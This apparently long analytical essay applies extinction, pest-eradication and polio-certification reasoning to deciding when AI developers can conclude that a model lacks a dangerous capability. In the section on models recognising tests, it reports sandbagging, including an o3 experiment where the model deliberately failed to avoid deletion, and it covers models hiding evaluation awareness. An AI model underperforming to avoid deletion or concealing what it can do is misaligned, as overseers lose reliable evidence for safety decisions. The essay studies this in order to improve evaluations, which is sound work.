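Even a careful filter might not justify declaring a capability extinct. If a developer were 90% sure that removing the material prevents the capability and 80% sure that it had removed everything relevant, the product would be 0.72. Under IUCN's thresholds, the capability would be tagged Possibly Extinct rather than Extinct, however many tests the model had failed.

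The main objection is that developers often can't produce a second source without making the model less useful. Doctors and researchers want a model that understands viruses, and a developer that removed everything useful for cyberattacks would have to remove a lot of ordinary programming. To reduce this loss, O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a filtered model and giving trusted users a separate database to consult. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove that part from the version that other users get. If this worked reliably, it would be a much better counterpart to extinction than current unlearning is.

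Without such a measure, a general-purpose model that had failed every test would still not qualify as lacking the capability, and the developer would have to keep the safeguards on. IUCN accepts a similar result for a species that many surveys have failed to find if nothing is known to have harmed it. Akçakaya and colleagues note that information about threats can be hard to get because it is often easier to see that a species is in trouble than to find out why.

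## How a hidden capability differs from a hidden population

Surveys, detection probabilities and evidence about threats have rough counterparts in AI testing. But a capability differs from a population of animals in at least six ways. Some of these differences weaken the case for presuming that a dangerous capability is present until someone shows otherwise, and others strengthen it.

### There may be no last record

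People had seen the Christmas Island shrew, which gave them a reason to presume that it survived. With a new model, it's possible that nobody has ever seen the dangerous capability. That alone considerably weakens the case for presuming that the model has it. For example, nobody has seen a pocket calculator design a virus, and we don't ask its maker to prove that it can't.

The starting probability, which can matter more than the searches do, therefore has to come from earlier models and the trend in their scores.

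The trend raises the starting probability for the newest models. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". If an earlier model has shown a capability, presuming that its successor has it too is probably better supported than presuming that a missing species survives, because most missing species were declining when last seen, whereas new models are usually better than old ones. The trend is less useful for judging a capability that no model has shown, and Redwood Research warns that progress on many capabilities may be unpredictable.

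Ecologists also sometimes study a population that may never have established itself. Between 2001 and 2006, people found four fox carcasses in Tasmania, where someone may have released foxes a few years earlier. They found no more from 2007 to 2012, and much of the other evidence was disputed. In *Quantifying Extinction Probabilities from Sighting Records*, Caley and Barry (2014) estimated whether any foxes remained. In one calculation, they used a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.8, because two of three fox introductions on other islands had succeeded. The years without carcasses reduced it to between 0.3 and 0.6. An evaluator who judges a new model by its predecessors similarly relies on a small sample of earlier cases.

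Methods for inferring extinction usually assume that the population was stable or shrinking, but an invading population, like the foxes, may be growing even while it is rare. Caley and Barry calculated the chance that foxes were still present in 2013, both with and without assuming a constant population.

| | Foxes arrived in 2001 | Foxes arrived in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant population | 6.2% | 13.9% |
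| Population free to grow or shrink | 26.9% | 40.7% |

A standard significance test on the same four carcasses would have rejected the foxes' survival at the 5% level. Caley and Barry don't recommend the more flexible model for general use, because four carcasses are too few to estimate its inputs, but they think it is useful for showing how much the result depends on the assumptions. A developer's successive models resemble the foxes more than the shrew, so a method designed for dwindling species will probably lead people to conclude too readily that the models lack a capability.

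### A capability comes in degrees

The slender-billed curlew is not extinct if even one bird is alive, but capabilities have no such natural dividing line. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to a great many texts, and one of them may be a correct protocol for growing a virus. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore counts only what a model can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, searching and training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when the model's average performance stays well above a chosen baseline and survives small changes in wording. Under either definition, whether a capability is present depends on a number that someone has to choose, such as the budget or the baseline.

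Whether a model has a dangerous capability also depends on who is using it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons by whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, the hypothetical user is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model could be decisive for one of these users and useless to the other.

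One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on price. A model crosses the threshold for AI research if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Cheaper computing could therefore push a model over the threshold without changing what it can do.

All this weakens IUCN's form of the presumption of presence. It is nearly always safe to presume that a model has a trace of some capability, but a developer learns very little from that. The claim that the model has enough of it to help a particular kind of attacker is much stronger and needs its own support.

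The boundaries of a species can also be unclear. The Alaotra grebe interbred with a more common relative, and Butchart and colleagues report that people saw birds with some of its characteristics in 1986 and 1988, after its last confirmed records. Someone had to decide whether those birds counted as Alaotra grebes. The Red List's threatened categories also depend on chosen numbers, such as 50 mature individuals. Conservationists can work with these numbers because they state them in advance. A developer could likewise specify the user, tools, budget and success rate before testing. Otherwise it could set the threshold just above the model's score.

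### A finding of absence can go out of date

The longer a missing species goes unseen, the stronger the case that it is gone. Assuming a constant population, Caley and Barry calculated that two more years without a carcass would cut the chance that foxes remained from 6.2% to 1.6%. But the case that an AI model lacks a capability weakens with time, because people keep inventing better tools and techniques that were not included in a test that found nothing last year.

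A test that finds no dangerous capability can later prove misleading in two ways. The model may have had the capability all along, as with a rediscovered bird. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have brought out hidden capabilities in numerous models, sometimes long after release. Or the finding may have been right, and something added later supplied what the model lacked. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists an unresolved objection of this kind to Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not covertly pursue goals of its own. The objection is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a model in use an ability to act stealthily that the tested model did not have.

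A finding that a capability is absent therefore needs an expiry date, which the developer can estimate with simple arithmetic. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month (an invented figure) that a new tool or technique will give the model the capability, and the developer wants to stay at least 90% sure of absence, which is IUCN's threshold for Extinct. If the developer starts out 97% sure, its confidence should fall below 90% in just under four months. If it starts out 91% sure, the finding lasts little more than two weeks. Even if it starts out certain, the finding expires after about five months.

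Frequent retesting can lower the quality of the tests, as Anthropic found in the first year of its policy, which required tests every three months. One round finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, and in October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Testing more often gives more recent results, but it isn't obvious how much quality is worth giving up for them.

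A date alone may not be enough, because a model can change a lot in a week. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for promising only to test on an "ongoing basis". It recommends deciding how often to test by both a fixed period and the growth in computing power used for training, with a safety margin for improvements made after training.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, want developers to justify how long a finding stays valid and say what behaviour would invalidate it. They point out that Google is working to give its models some of the abilities that the safety case assumes they lack, because those abilities also make the models more useful. In conservation, the body that certifies an extinction is rarely also trying to increase the species'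 population.

Extinction is permanent only when it is worldwide. The last known wild Spix's macaw, a Brazilian parrot, disappeared in 2000, but others survived in captivity, so a successful release could return the species to the wild. Similarly, a finding that Tasmania has no foxes remains true only while port controls keep them out. An AI model that lacks a capability could likewise gain it when its tools change, which suggests testing the model again after such changes.

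If findings of absence expire, the presumption of presence is stronger for a capability than for a species. After the IUCN lists a species as Extinct, only new evidence revives the presumption that it survives. When a finding that a model lacks a capability expires, evaluators should again presume that the model has it, even if nobody has seen any sign of it.

### Training can create what testers were looking for

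Training a model to reveal an ability may teach it that ability, whereas trapping shrews cannot create one. A success after training can therefore lead to the error of false presence, which here means concluding that the model already had an ability it lacked. This weakens the presumption of presence, because training is the strongest method of elicitation and also the most likely to give a false positive.

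In an extreme example from Redwood Research, even a model as small as GPT-2 could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appeared in its prompt, so its success after training would show little about what it could do before. Prompts can supply an ability too. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without effectively providing it. To test whether a model can translate French words, a tester can reasonably ask it to imitate a professional translator, but not paste in a French-English dictionary.

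In a common training method, the developer rewards good answers and applies a penalty, of strength β, that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose answer A is rare, answer B is common, and A's reward is higher by R. Li and Liu show that ideal training of this kind multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(R/β).

If A starts out 10,000 times less likely than B, it is 1.5% as likely as B when R/β is 5. The two are equally likely when R/β is about 9.2, and A is 16 times as likely as B when R/β is 12. The model's behaviour can therefore change abruptly even though it could always have produced A. If A's original probability were zero, no reward would raise it, and the ability would have to come from another source, such as expert examples, a search procedure or a new tool.

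Li and Liu suggest checking whether the original model produces the behaviour when given many more attempts. If it does, the training probably elicited the ability. Otherwise, the training may have created it, or the task may need so many unlikely steps in a row that repeated attempts would never complete it.

Another clue is how much the model had to learn. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) add up the model's prediction error on each example just before it trains on that example, then subtract the error the trained model would still have on the same number of new examples. The result, in bits, is roughly how much useful information the model learned from training.

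Two hypothetical models each train on 100 examples, and both go from 2 bits of surprise per answer to 0.1. One drops to 0.1 after a single example, so it has absorbed 1.9 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100 and absorbs about 95 bits. Their scores before and after are identical, but the first model probably already had the capability. *Bits That Count* reports that in real models, eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one. However, a model that is only learning the expected answer format also improves quickly at first.

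The speed of learning is a similar clue to whether training elicited knowledge or taught it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes training a model on medical terms and their identifiers. The model finished learning the pairs it already half knew by the tenth pass through the data but was still learning unfamiliar ones through the twentieth, so the same training elicited some facts and taught others.

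Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this into a test by restricting how much of a model could change. They used an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier large search had found prompts that triggered this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour while updating only 5% of the adjustable numbers. The false claims about code reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced, and the other two behaviours reached 0%. When all the numbers were trained, the model learned all three behaviours and the difference disappeared.

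This is close to what a tester needs, but Kane and colleagues studied habits that the models were capable of, not abilities they might lack. They also did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The method requires a baseline, such as a similar model without the behaviour.

For safety, it may not matter much whether training revealed a capability or taught it. If ten examples are enough, any attacker who can train the model in effect has the capability. If it takes a large dataset that only a few laboratories could assemble, most attackers don't have it. Testers should report how much training a success took and who else could do the same. The possibility that training may have taught the capability is a better reason to relax safeguards when the model stays on its developer's servers and users can't train it than when anyone can download it.

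Biologists can also get misleading evidence that an animal is present, though not by creating the animal. In 2001 someone in Tasmania reported shooting a fox and produced a skin said to be from it, but not the carcass. Others questioned whether the evidence was genuine, and Caley and Barry left it out of their calculations. Even a real skin would not have proved that there was a fox in Tasmania, since it could have come from the mainland.

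### A model may recognise the test

Some models reason about the purpose of a test, whereas a shy animal may avoid people without wondering why they have come. Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test and came across a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, though nobody had told it to protect itself.

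Models are also becoming less open about noticing that they are being tested. O'Brien cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. OpenAI has found that models can reason so elaborately about how they will be scored that researchers struggle to answer questions such as "does the model think it's in an alignment evaluation?"

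If a model may be deliberately hiding a capability, there is more reason to presume the capability is present, because failing a test is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. One reason is that the tests may share a blind spot, which repeating them cannot remove. Barrett and colleagues found this weakness in Google DeepMind's case that its model lacked stealth capabilities. DeepMind had no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, and its stealth tests were less independent than a reader might assume from how many there were. The results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the ability in real use.

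A larger bird population is easier to find, but a more capable AI model may be better at hiding what it can do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a capability is absent, a 25% chance that the model has a weak form of it and a 25% chance that it has a strong form. A test would reveal the weak form 90% of the time, but the strong form only 30% of the time, because a model that strong often recognises the test and underperforms. If the test finds nothing, the chance of absence rises to 71% and the chance of the weak form falls to about 4%, but the chance of the strong form, which is more dangerous, is still 25%.

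Recognition would matter less if it were independent from one test to the next. A model with an 80% chance of recognising each of 20 tests would then fail to recognise at least one about 99% of the time, and might show its ability there. But tests by the same team tend to share giveaways, and a model that isn't sure may hold back anyway. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models tell tests from real use, notes that a model may also use its knowledge of the test to cheat, which would presumably inflate its score.

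Redwood Research thinks that if a sandbagging model underperforms on only a few tasks, the gap may stand out, and that if it underperforms on many, ordinary training is likely to remove the behavior. This is reassuring for skills that developers use every day, but less so for a rare skill where nobody knows what score to expect.

Another reply is that, for misuse, the only abilities that matter are those humans can get out of a model, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out. This reply works only if the model hides the ability from everyone. A model that underperforms only when it recognises a test would not underperform for a real attacker.

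Searches for animals can also depend on one another, even when the animal does no reasoning. A rat that has escaped from one trap may avoid the next. Caley and Barry note that an invading population may settle where people are less likely to detect it, which makes every later search less likely to find it and extinction seem more likely than it is. Biologists usually respond by changing the method, since a rat that has learned to avoid traps will still walk past a camera. But a model that has inferred what the testers are trying to find out may also recognize the purpose of the new method.

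If a model might be concealing a capability, a low score is weaker evidence that the capability is absent, but it isn't evidence that the capability is present. A tester who treats every low score as suspicious will end up like the auditors who were 95% sure that an honest model was sandbagging, and will never be able to clear any model.

### Testers can copy a model and look inside it

A biologist has only one Christmas Island to survey and can't repeat a night under the same conditions. AI testers can run ten thousand copies of a model at once, and each can start with no memory of the others' tests, so it can't learn from them the way a rat learns to avoid traps. Testers can also give two copies the same task and hint to only one of them that it is a test. If their scores differ consistently, recognizing the test is probably affecting the results.

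Researchers can look inside the model too. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses probes to study whether a model recognises a test. They can also see how little of a model has to change before an ability appears, whereas biologists can't find a hidden curlew by making small changes to a marsh. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen numbers in a model could close up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully trained one.

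These advantages usefully weaken the presumption of presence by giving a developer better ways to overturn it. But copies help less than they seem to, because ten thousand identical copies share the same training and the same blind spots. Testing them all is a bit like questioning one witness ten thousand times. Copying also can't replace the years in which people think of new methods, so running ten thousand copies for a day is not equivalent to the thirty years IUCN waited before declaring the slender-billed curlew extinct.

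Outside evaluators get only part of the benefit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests, build suitable tools or repeat tests that went wrong, so their elicitation can be shallow. O'Brien adds that they often lack the access they need, which could include access to a model's internal activity. This is a serious gap. Barrett and colleagues argue, from experience in other safety-critical industries, that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a decision where a mistake could cause severe harm.

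Biologists are beginning to gain a limited form of the same advantage, because they can keep the sound recordings from a survey and search them again when better software becomes available. A developer that keeps its old models can likewise test them again with new elicitation methods, and any capability that turned up would show what the original tests had missed.

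## How officials declare a pest or a disease gone

People who try to wipe out harmful organisms may be a better guide for AI testers than people who protect rare ones, because dangerous capabilities, like pests, are unwanted. People who eradicate pests also have to decide what a run of failed searches means. In January 2008, two years after the last detection, officials in New South Wales declared Goodwood Island free of yellow crazy ants, one of the pests that had reached Christmas Island. Two years without a detection is a common rule of thumb for animal pests, and three to five years for weeds, whose seeds can lie in the soil.

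Declaring a pest gone too early is an error of false absence, like declaring a rare species extinct too early. The mistake with a rare species, called the Romeo error, harms the species itself, whereas a weed wrongly declared gone does well and harms farmers and native plants. An AI capability that a developer wrongly declares absent seems closer to the weed.

### When to stop looking for a weed

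A fixed wait doesn't depend on how hard anyone looked or how much damage a mistake would do. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) proposed that officials instead stop surveying for a weed when the expected total of two costs is lowest. These are the cost of further surveys, which may be unnecessary because the weed is already gone, and the cost of the weed's escape if officials stop too early.

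In practice, this means searching again as long as the next survey should save more than it costs. Suppose a survey costs $10,000 and a mistaken declaration would cost $500,000. After one survey without a find, there is a 40% chance that the weed is still there, and each further one cuts that chance by 60%. (All these figures are invented.)

| Surveys without a find | Chance the weed is still there | Expected cost of declaring it gone | Expected saving from one more survey |
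|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| 2 | 16% | $80,000 | $48,000 |
| 3 | 6.4% | $32,000 | $19,200 |
| 4 | 2.6% | $12,800 | $7,680 |
| 5 | 1.0% | $5,120 | $3,072 |

Officials should stop after the fourth survey, because a fifth would cost $10,000 and save only $7,680. A looser version of the rule is to search until the expected cost of a mistake falls below the price of a survey. This version would require the fifth survey, so it is slightly too cautious.

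If a mistake cost $5 million instead, they should stop after seven surveys. Multiplying the cost by ten adds only three surveys because each one removes most of the remaining risk. Extra surveys would not reduce the risk this much if they all shared a blind spot.

Regan and colleagues applied their method to *Helenium amarum*, a North American weed that had occupied a site of more than 50 hectares in Queensland. They found that officials had been cautious in deciding when to stop searching, given the plausible range for each input. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* points out that the method needs estimates of how detectable and how persistent the species is, which are hard to make, and suggests using the pattern of past sightings instead.

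### Foxes on one island and cats on another

Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues, in *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, did the same calculation for red foxes on Phillip Island in Victoria, Australia. Foxes were the main reason the island's little penguins had fallen from ten colonies to one. Almost 500,000 visitors a year pay to watch the penguins come ashore. Since the 1980s, staff had recorded the hours they spent on baiting, trapping, hunting and other methods, and how many foxes each method removed. From these records, the researchers estimated that about 11 foxes remained in June 2012. They then calculated what staff should do if they kept up the same effort and never found another fox.

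Fox control cost AU$160,000 a year. If staff stopped too soon, the foxes could recover, and repeating six years of work would cost AU$960,000. The expected cost was lowest if staff declared success after three years without a fox, when there would be a 69% chance that the foxes were gone. That cost was about AU$620,000, which is AU$320,000 for control (the first of the three years isn't counted) plus 31% of AU$960,000. Staff who wanted to be 90% sure would have to wait seven years, at an expected cost of about AU$1 million.

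A species with a 69% chance of being absent would only be listed as Possibly Extinct. That chance is enough here because the estimated cost of a mistake includes only repeating the work, and leaves out lost tourism and dead penguins. If a mistake cost 100 times the yearly budget instead of six times, the best wait would be nine years. Rout and colleagues think managers might reasonably wait longer than three years, and offer the calculation to show the trade-off rather than to set a date.

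They also warn that the 69% may be optimistic, because years of baiting and trapping leave behind the foxes that avoid baits and traps. A developer that keeps training a model until it fails a particular test could have the same problem, because any remaining ability would be one that the test misses.

Waiting too long to declare a pest gone uses up money and can also delay conservation work. According to the University of Melbourne, eradicating foxes made it safe to reintroduce eastern barred bandicoots to the island in 2017. Victoria had classified the species as extinct in the wild, and releasing it while foxes might still be there would have been unwise.

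*Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California* (Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues, 2010) estimated that after 57 cats had been removed from the island, the most likely number left was one, with a 25% chance of at least two. Staff then found and removed two. Repeating the whole project would have cost US$1.4 million, while searching for signs of cats cost about $76 a kilometre. Under the cost rule, staff could stop after searching 75 kilometres without finding a sign, at a cost of about $5,700. They covered 270 kilometres and also ran cameras, which seems sensible when extra certainty costs so little.

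Unlike the people who looked for the Christmas Island shrew, both teams had already caught dozens of their target animals, so they could measure how well their methods worked on that population. AI testers are in this position only when a model has shown the capability and the developer has then tried to remove it.

### When nobody knows whether the population is growing

Survivors become easier to find if they breed. Rout and colleagues assumed that without control the foxes would increase by 32% a year, which would quadruple their number in five years. If officials know that a pest multiplies this fast, several years without a detection are strong evidence that it has gone.

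Officials often don't know whether a pest or disease is gone. Caley and Barry estimated a 6.2% chance that foxes survived in Tasmania when they assumed a constant population, but 26.9% when they allowed for anything from a fivefold fall to a doubling each year.

The chance rose because, according to the model, the fox population was probably shrinking rather than growing unseen. A smaller population leaves fewer carcasses, so six years without one could mean either that no foxes were left or that a few survived undetected. The constant model made the second explanation very unlikely. It put the yearly chance of finding a carcass at about 51% for as long as any foxes survived, and at that rate six years in a row without one would happen only about 1% of the time.

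An older model that assumes a decline is a poor choice for an invading species, because it gives growth a probability of zero before anyone has looked at the data, and finding more carcasses cannot change that probability. Caley and Barry think researchers may have to build a suitable model for each case.

Assumptions that look neutral can decide much of the result. Caley and Barry made only mild assumptions about survival and detection in their constant model, but together these implied a 1.8% chance that foxes would survive to the end of the period. Adding the carcass record raised this to 6.2%. An AI developer using a similar model should check what the starting values imply about the capability before adding any test results, even if those values look neutral.

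### Certifying Africa free of wild polio

In August 2020, an independent commission of 16 experts certified that the 47 countries of the World Health Organization's African Region were free of wild poliovirus. The last known case had been in Nigeria, four years earlier. Certification required at least three years without wild virus from any source, with surveillance that met a set standard during that time. Each country submitted its evidence to a national committee, and the regional commission reviewed it. A separate global commission is responsible for certifying the whole world.

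Countries had to show that they would have noticed polio if it had been there. Polio is one of several causes of sudden limp paralysis in children. Others, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, occur at a fairly steady rate whether or not there is any polio. The standard therefore requires a country to find at least one case of non-polio paralysis a year for every 100,000 children under 15. The country must also collect two stool samples, at least a day apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis, from at least 80% of patients.

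A country with five million children should find at least 50 cases of paralysis a year that polio didn't cause. If it reports 60 and all test negative for polio, its doctors are evidently noticing paralysis and sending in samples. If it reports none, they have probably stopped looking. These cases serve as the kind of positive control that Kaur recommends for AI tests, except that nobody has to create them.

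The standard measures how well a country finds paralysed children, but only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis. Roughly 600 infections give a 95% chance of at least one paralysed child. The three-year wait helps because a virus that is still spreading will probably infect that many people in that time. Many countries also test sewage, which can reveal the virus when nobody is ill.

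With a shorter waiting period, officials might have declared polio gone from Nigeria while it was still spreading. The country had no known cases after July 2014, and in September 2015 the World Health Organization took it off the list of countries where polio was endemic. In August 2016, officials reported new cases among children in Borno, a state where the insurgent group Boko Haram had kept health workers out of many areas. The virus was most closely related to a strain last seen there in 2011, so it had been spreading undetected for about five years. A two-year waiting period, like the one for the ants, would have ended at about the time these children fell ill. Under the three-year rule, officials still had another year to wait, so they had no certificate to withdraw.

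But three years may not have been long enough either, since the virus had gone undetected for five. It was missed because of a gap in reporting. A country can meet the national standard while one district reports almost nothing. The virus's genetic sequence revealed the gap, because it changes at a fairly regular rate and so gives a rough measure of how long the virus has gone undetected.

Surveillance for wild polio continued after Africa's certification. In February 2022, Malawi announced that the virus had paralysed a child. Sequencing linked the virus to Pakistan, so Africa kept its certification. Health workers vaccinated millions of children in Malawi and neighbouring countries. Mozambique found more cases before officials declared the outbreak over in 2024.

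A correct certification can also lead to harm. The global commission declared type 2 wild poliovirus eradicated in 2015, and the next year countries removed type 2 from the routine oral vaccine. That vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which can spread where few people are immune and regain the ability to paralyse. With fewer children protected against type 2, outbreaks of vaccine-derived strains paralysed more than 3,000 children. The wild virus had not come back, but the vaccine had also been protecting children against the vaccine-derived strains, which the certificate did not cover. A developer that removes a safeguard because one capability is absent should check what else the safeguard was preventing.

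### What an AI developer could copy

IUCN asks assessors to estimate how likely their surveys were to find a species, but doesn't require them to demonstrate that likelihood. Disease and pest officials often state in advance how likely their surveillance should be to find the organism if at least a certain amount were present, such as one occupied square on a map. An AI developer could also set a minimum level to detect, such as a success rate of 1 in 1,000 for a novice with a named set of tools.

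Bayes' rule then gives the required sensitivity. If officials are already 90% sure that a pest has gone and want to be 95% sure, their surveillance needs a 53% chance of finding any survivors. To be 99% sure, they need 91%. A developer that starts from even odds and wants to reach IUCN's threshold of 0.9 needs tests with about an 89% chance of detecting the capability if it is present. If its tests reveal the capability in only half of the comparable models known to have it, the developer knows in advance that a clean result won't be enough.

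A developer could release a model with its safeguards on during the waiting period while testers keep trying new methods, just as countries kept vaccinating during the three years without polio. Only the decision to remove the safeguards would have to wait. Testing would have to continue after that decision, as polio surveillance did, because new methods can appear later.

The developer would also need a plan in case the capability turned up. Health agencies kept a stockpile of type 2 polio vaccine after removing it from routine use. For a model on a company's own servers, the equivalent would be safeguards that staff can switch back on within hours, and a named person with the authority to do it. The developer has no comparable option for a model that people have already downloaded.

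### Where pests and viruses differ from capabilities

Poliovirus has to keep infecting people to survive, and those infections eventually reveal it. But a capability in a finished model can go unused for years without weakening, so a year in which nobody tests the model provides almost no evidence that the capability is absent.

Release brings in millions of users, who might discover a capability by accident and report it, much as members of the public report foxes. But while the parents of a paralysed child want a doctor to see their child, someone who gets a working attack out of a model has strong reasons to keep quiet. An absence of reports is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the most dangerous capabilities than that it lacks harmless ones.

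The cost rule also needs care, because it only determines when to stop searching. Officials normally declare a weed gone when they stop searching for it, but stopping tests on an AI model and clearing it can be very different decisions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a capability that would cause $10 billion of harm if the developer wrongly cleared it. If the model has the capability, there is a one-in-five chance that it lies in a blind spot, where the tests can't find it. Each week of testing costs $2 million and has an even chance of finding the capability if it lies outside the blind spot. On these invented figures, the developer should stop after seven weeks, when another week would save only about $1.6 million. Clearing the model could still be a bad decision, because the expected harm would be about $100 million, nearly all of it from the blind spot. The developer could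 stop testing and keep the safeguards, or look for a method without that blind spot.

On Phillip Island, the agency that paid for the searches would also have paid to repeat the work. An AI developer pays for testing and delay, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. If the developer puts only its own losses into the formula, it will stop searching too soon.

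## Who should bear the burden of proof for AI capabilities

After testing a model, a developer must decide whether to keep its safeguards on. It could lift them from a model that has the dangerous capability, or keep them on a model that lacks it. The worse the first mistake is compared with the second, the surer the developer should be that the capability is absent before it lifts the safeguards.

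### How sure a developer has to be

Let q be the probability that the capability is present, given all the evidence. Let C be the cost of false absence (lifting safeguards that the model needed) and c the cost of false presence (keeping safeguards that it didn't need). Comparing the expected costs, as with extinction listings, shows that lifting the safeguards is the cheaper choice only when

q < c/(c + C)

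The nine-to-one cost ratio is only inferred from IUCN's 0.9 threshold. *Inferring extinctions III* weighs the costs on each side, but some, such as scientists' lost credibility, have no obvious monetary value.

For a capability that could help someone start an epidemic, the ratio could be much higher. At a thousand to one, the developer should lift the safeguards only if the probability that the capability is present is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Tests that fail to find the capability can't bring the probability that low if they share a blind spot of any appreciable size. The table shows the largest blind spot at which an unlimited number of such tests would still justify lifting the safeguards, which depends on how likely the capability seemed before testing.

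| Ratio of C to c | Probability of presence must be below | Largest blind spot, starting from 50% | Largest blind spot, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 11% | No tests needed |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 1% | 19% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.19% |

Nobody can currently show that a set of tests misses a capability in only 0.1% of the models that have it. By the rule of three, testers would have to find the capability in about 3,000 independent models known to have it, without missing one. Showing even the 1.9% miss rate in the last column would take about 160 such models, and Taylor and colleagues' auditing game had two.

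The ratio is easy to exaggerate. C is the damage an attack would do, multiplied by how much lifting the safeguards would raise the chance of one, because lifting them may not lead to an attack and keeping them may not prevent one. Suppose an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and lifting the safeguards from a model with the capability would raise the chance of one by 1 percentage point. C is then $10 billion. If the safeguards cost users $10 million in lost work, the ratio is a thousand to one. Someone who thinks the chance would rise by only 0.01 points gets a ratio of ten to one for the same epidemic. People who seem to disagree about how much testing is enough may actually disagree about how much lifting the safeguards would raise the chance of an attack.

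The rule applies to each safeguard separately, because each has its own cost. If C is $10 billion and there is a 5% chance that the model has the capability, a $10 million filter on dangerous virology questions should clearly stay. A one-year release delay costing $2 billion would make sense only if the probability were above about 17%. Once the filter is working, the delay is even harder to justify, because there is less harm left to prevent.

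### Where the burden could fall

Some people think developers should have to show that a model is safe, much as a drug company has to run trials before a regulator lets it sell a medicine. Barnett and Thiergart come close to this when they ask regulators to halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. One reason to put the burden on developers is that wrongly concluding a dangerous capability is absent can do serious harm. Another is that tests can miss a capability, so a rule that treats a model as safe whenever they find nothing could let a dangerous model through. Developers also have the model, the computers and most of the people who know how to get the best out of it.

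Incentives may be a better argument than any of these. If outside evaluators have to show that a model is dangerous, the developer gains by giving them little time and poor access, because a model is officially considered safe when a weak search finds nothing. If the developer has to show that a dangerous capability is absent, it has to keep the safeguards after a weak search.

However, a developer that bears the burden has a reason to design tests that look thorough and find nothing, so it shouldn't also set the standard of proof. Suppose safeguards cost a developer $500 million, of which $400 million comes from customers switching to rivals. Wrongly lifting them would cause $10 billion of harm, of which the developer would pay $1 billion. Counting only its own costs, the developer would lift the safeguards once the probability that the capability was present fell below 33%. Customers switching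 to rivals is mostly not a loss to society, so for society c is about $100 million and the threshold is about 1%.

The opposite position is that a model should count as safe until an evaluator shows that it is dangerous. One advantage is that both sides can check a working attack, whereas they can argue endlessly about what else the testers could have tried before claiming that a capability is absent. Another is that most AI models have no dangerous capabilities, so testing them all would waste effort. But this approach works only if evaluators can find a capability that exists, and they often can't when they have three weeks or less and no access to the model's internal activity.

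A third view is that the burden should depend on how severe the harm could be and how likely the capability is. Engineers already work this way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" between everyday reliability and the reliability of aircraft. In the cost rule, severity changes C, which changes the standard of proof.

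Who bears the burden of proof can depend on how likely the model is to have the capability. If that probability is above c/(c + C) before any testing, the safeguards should be on, and the developer should have to provide evidence for lifting them. If it is below that, the safeguards should be off, and anyone who wants them on should have to provide evidence of danger. When C is a thousand times c, the cutoff is a probability of about one in a thousand. A small translation model with a one-in-a-million chance of being able to help someone grow a virus would then need no virology tests, but a large new model whose predecessor nearly crossed the capability threshold would.

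This seems the most defensible of the three, but someone has to estimate the starting probability for each model, and developers would be tempted to guess low. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by using a proxy. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

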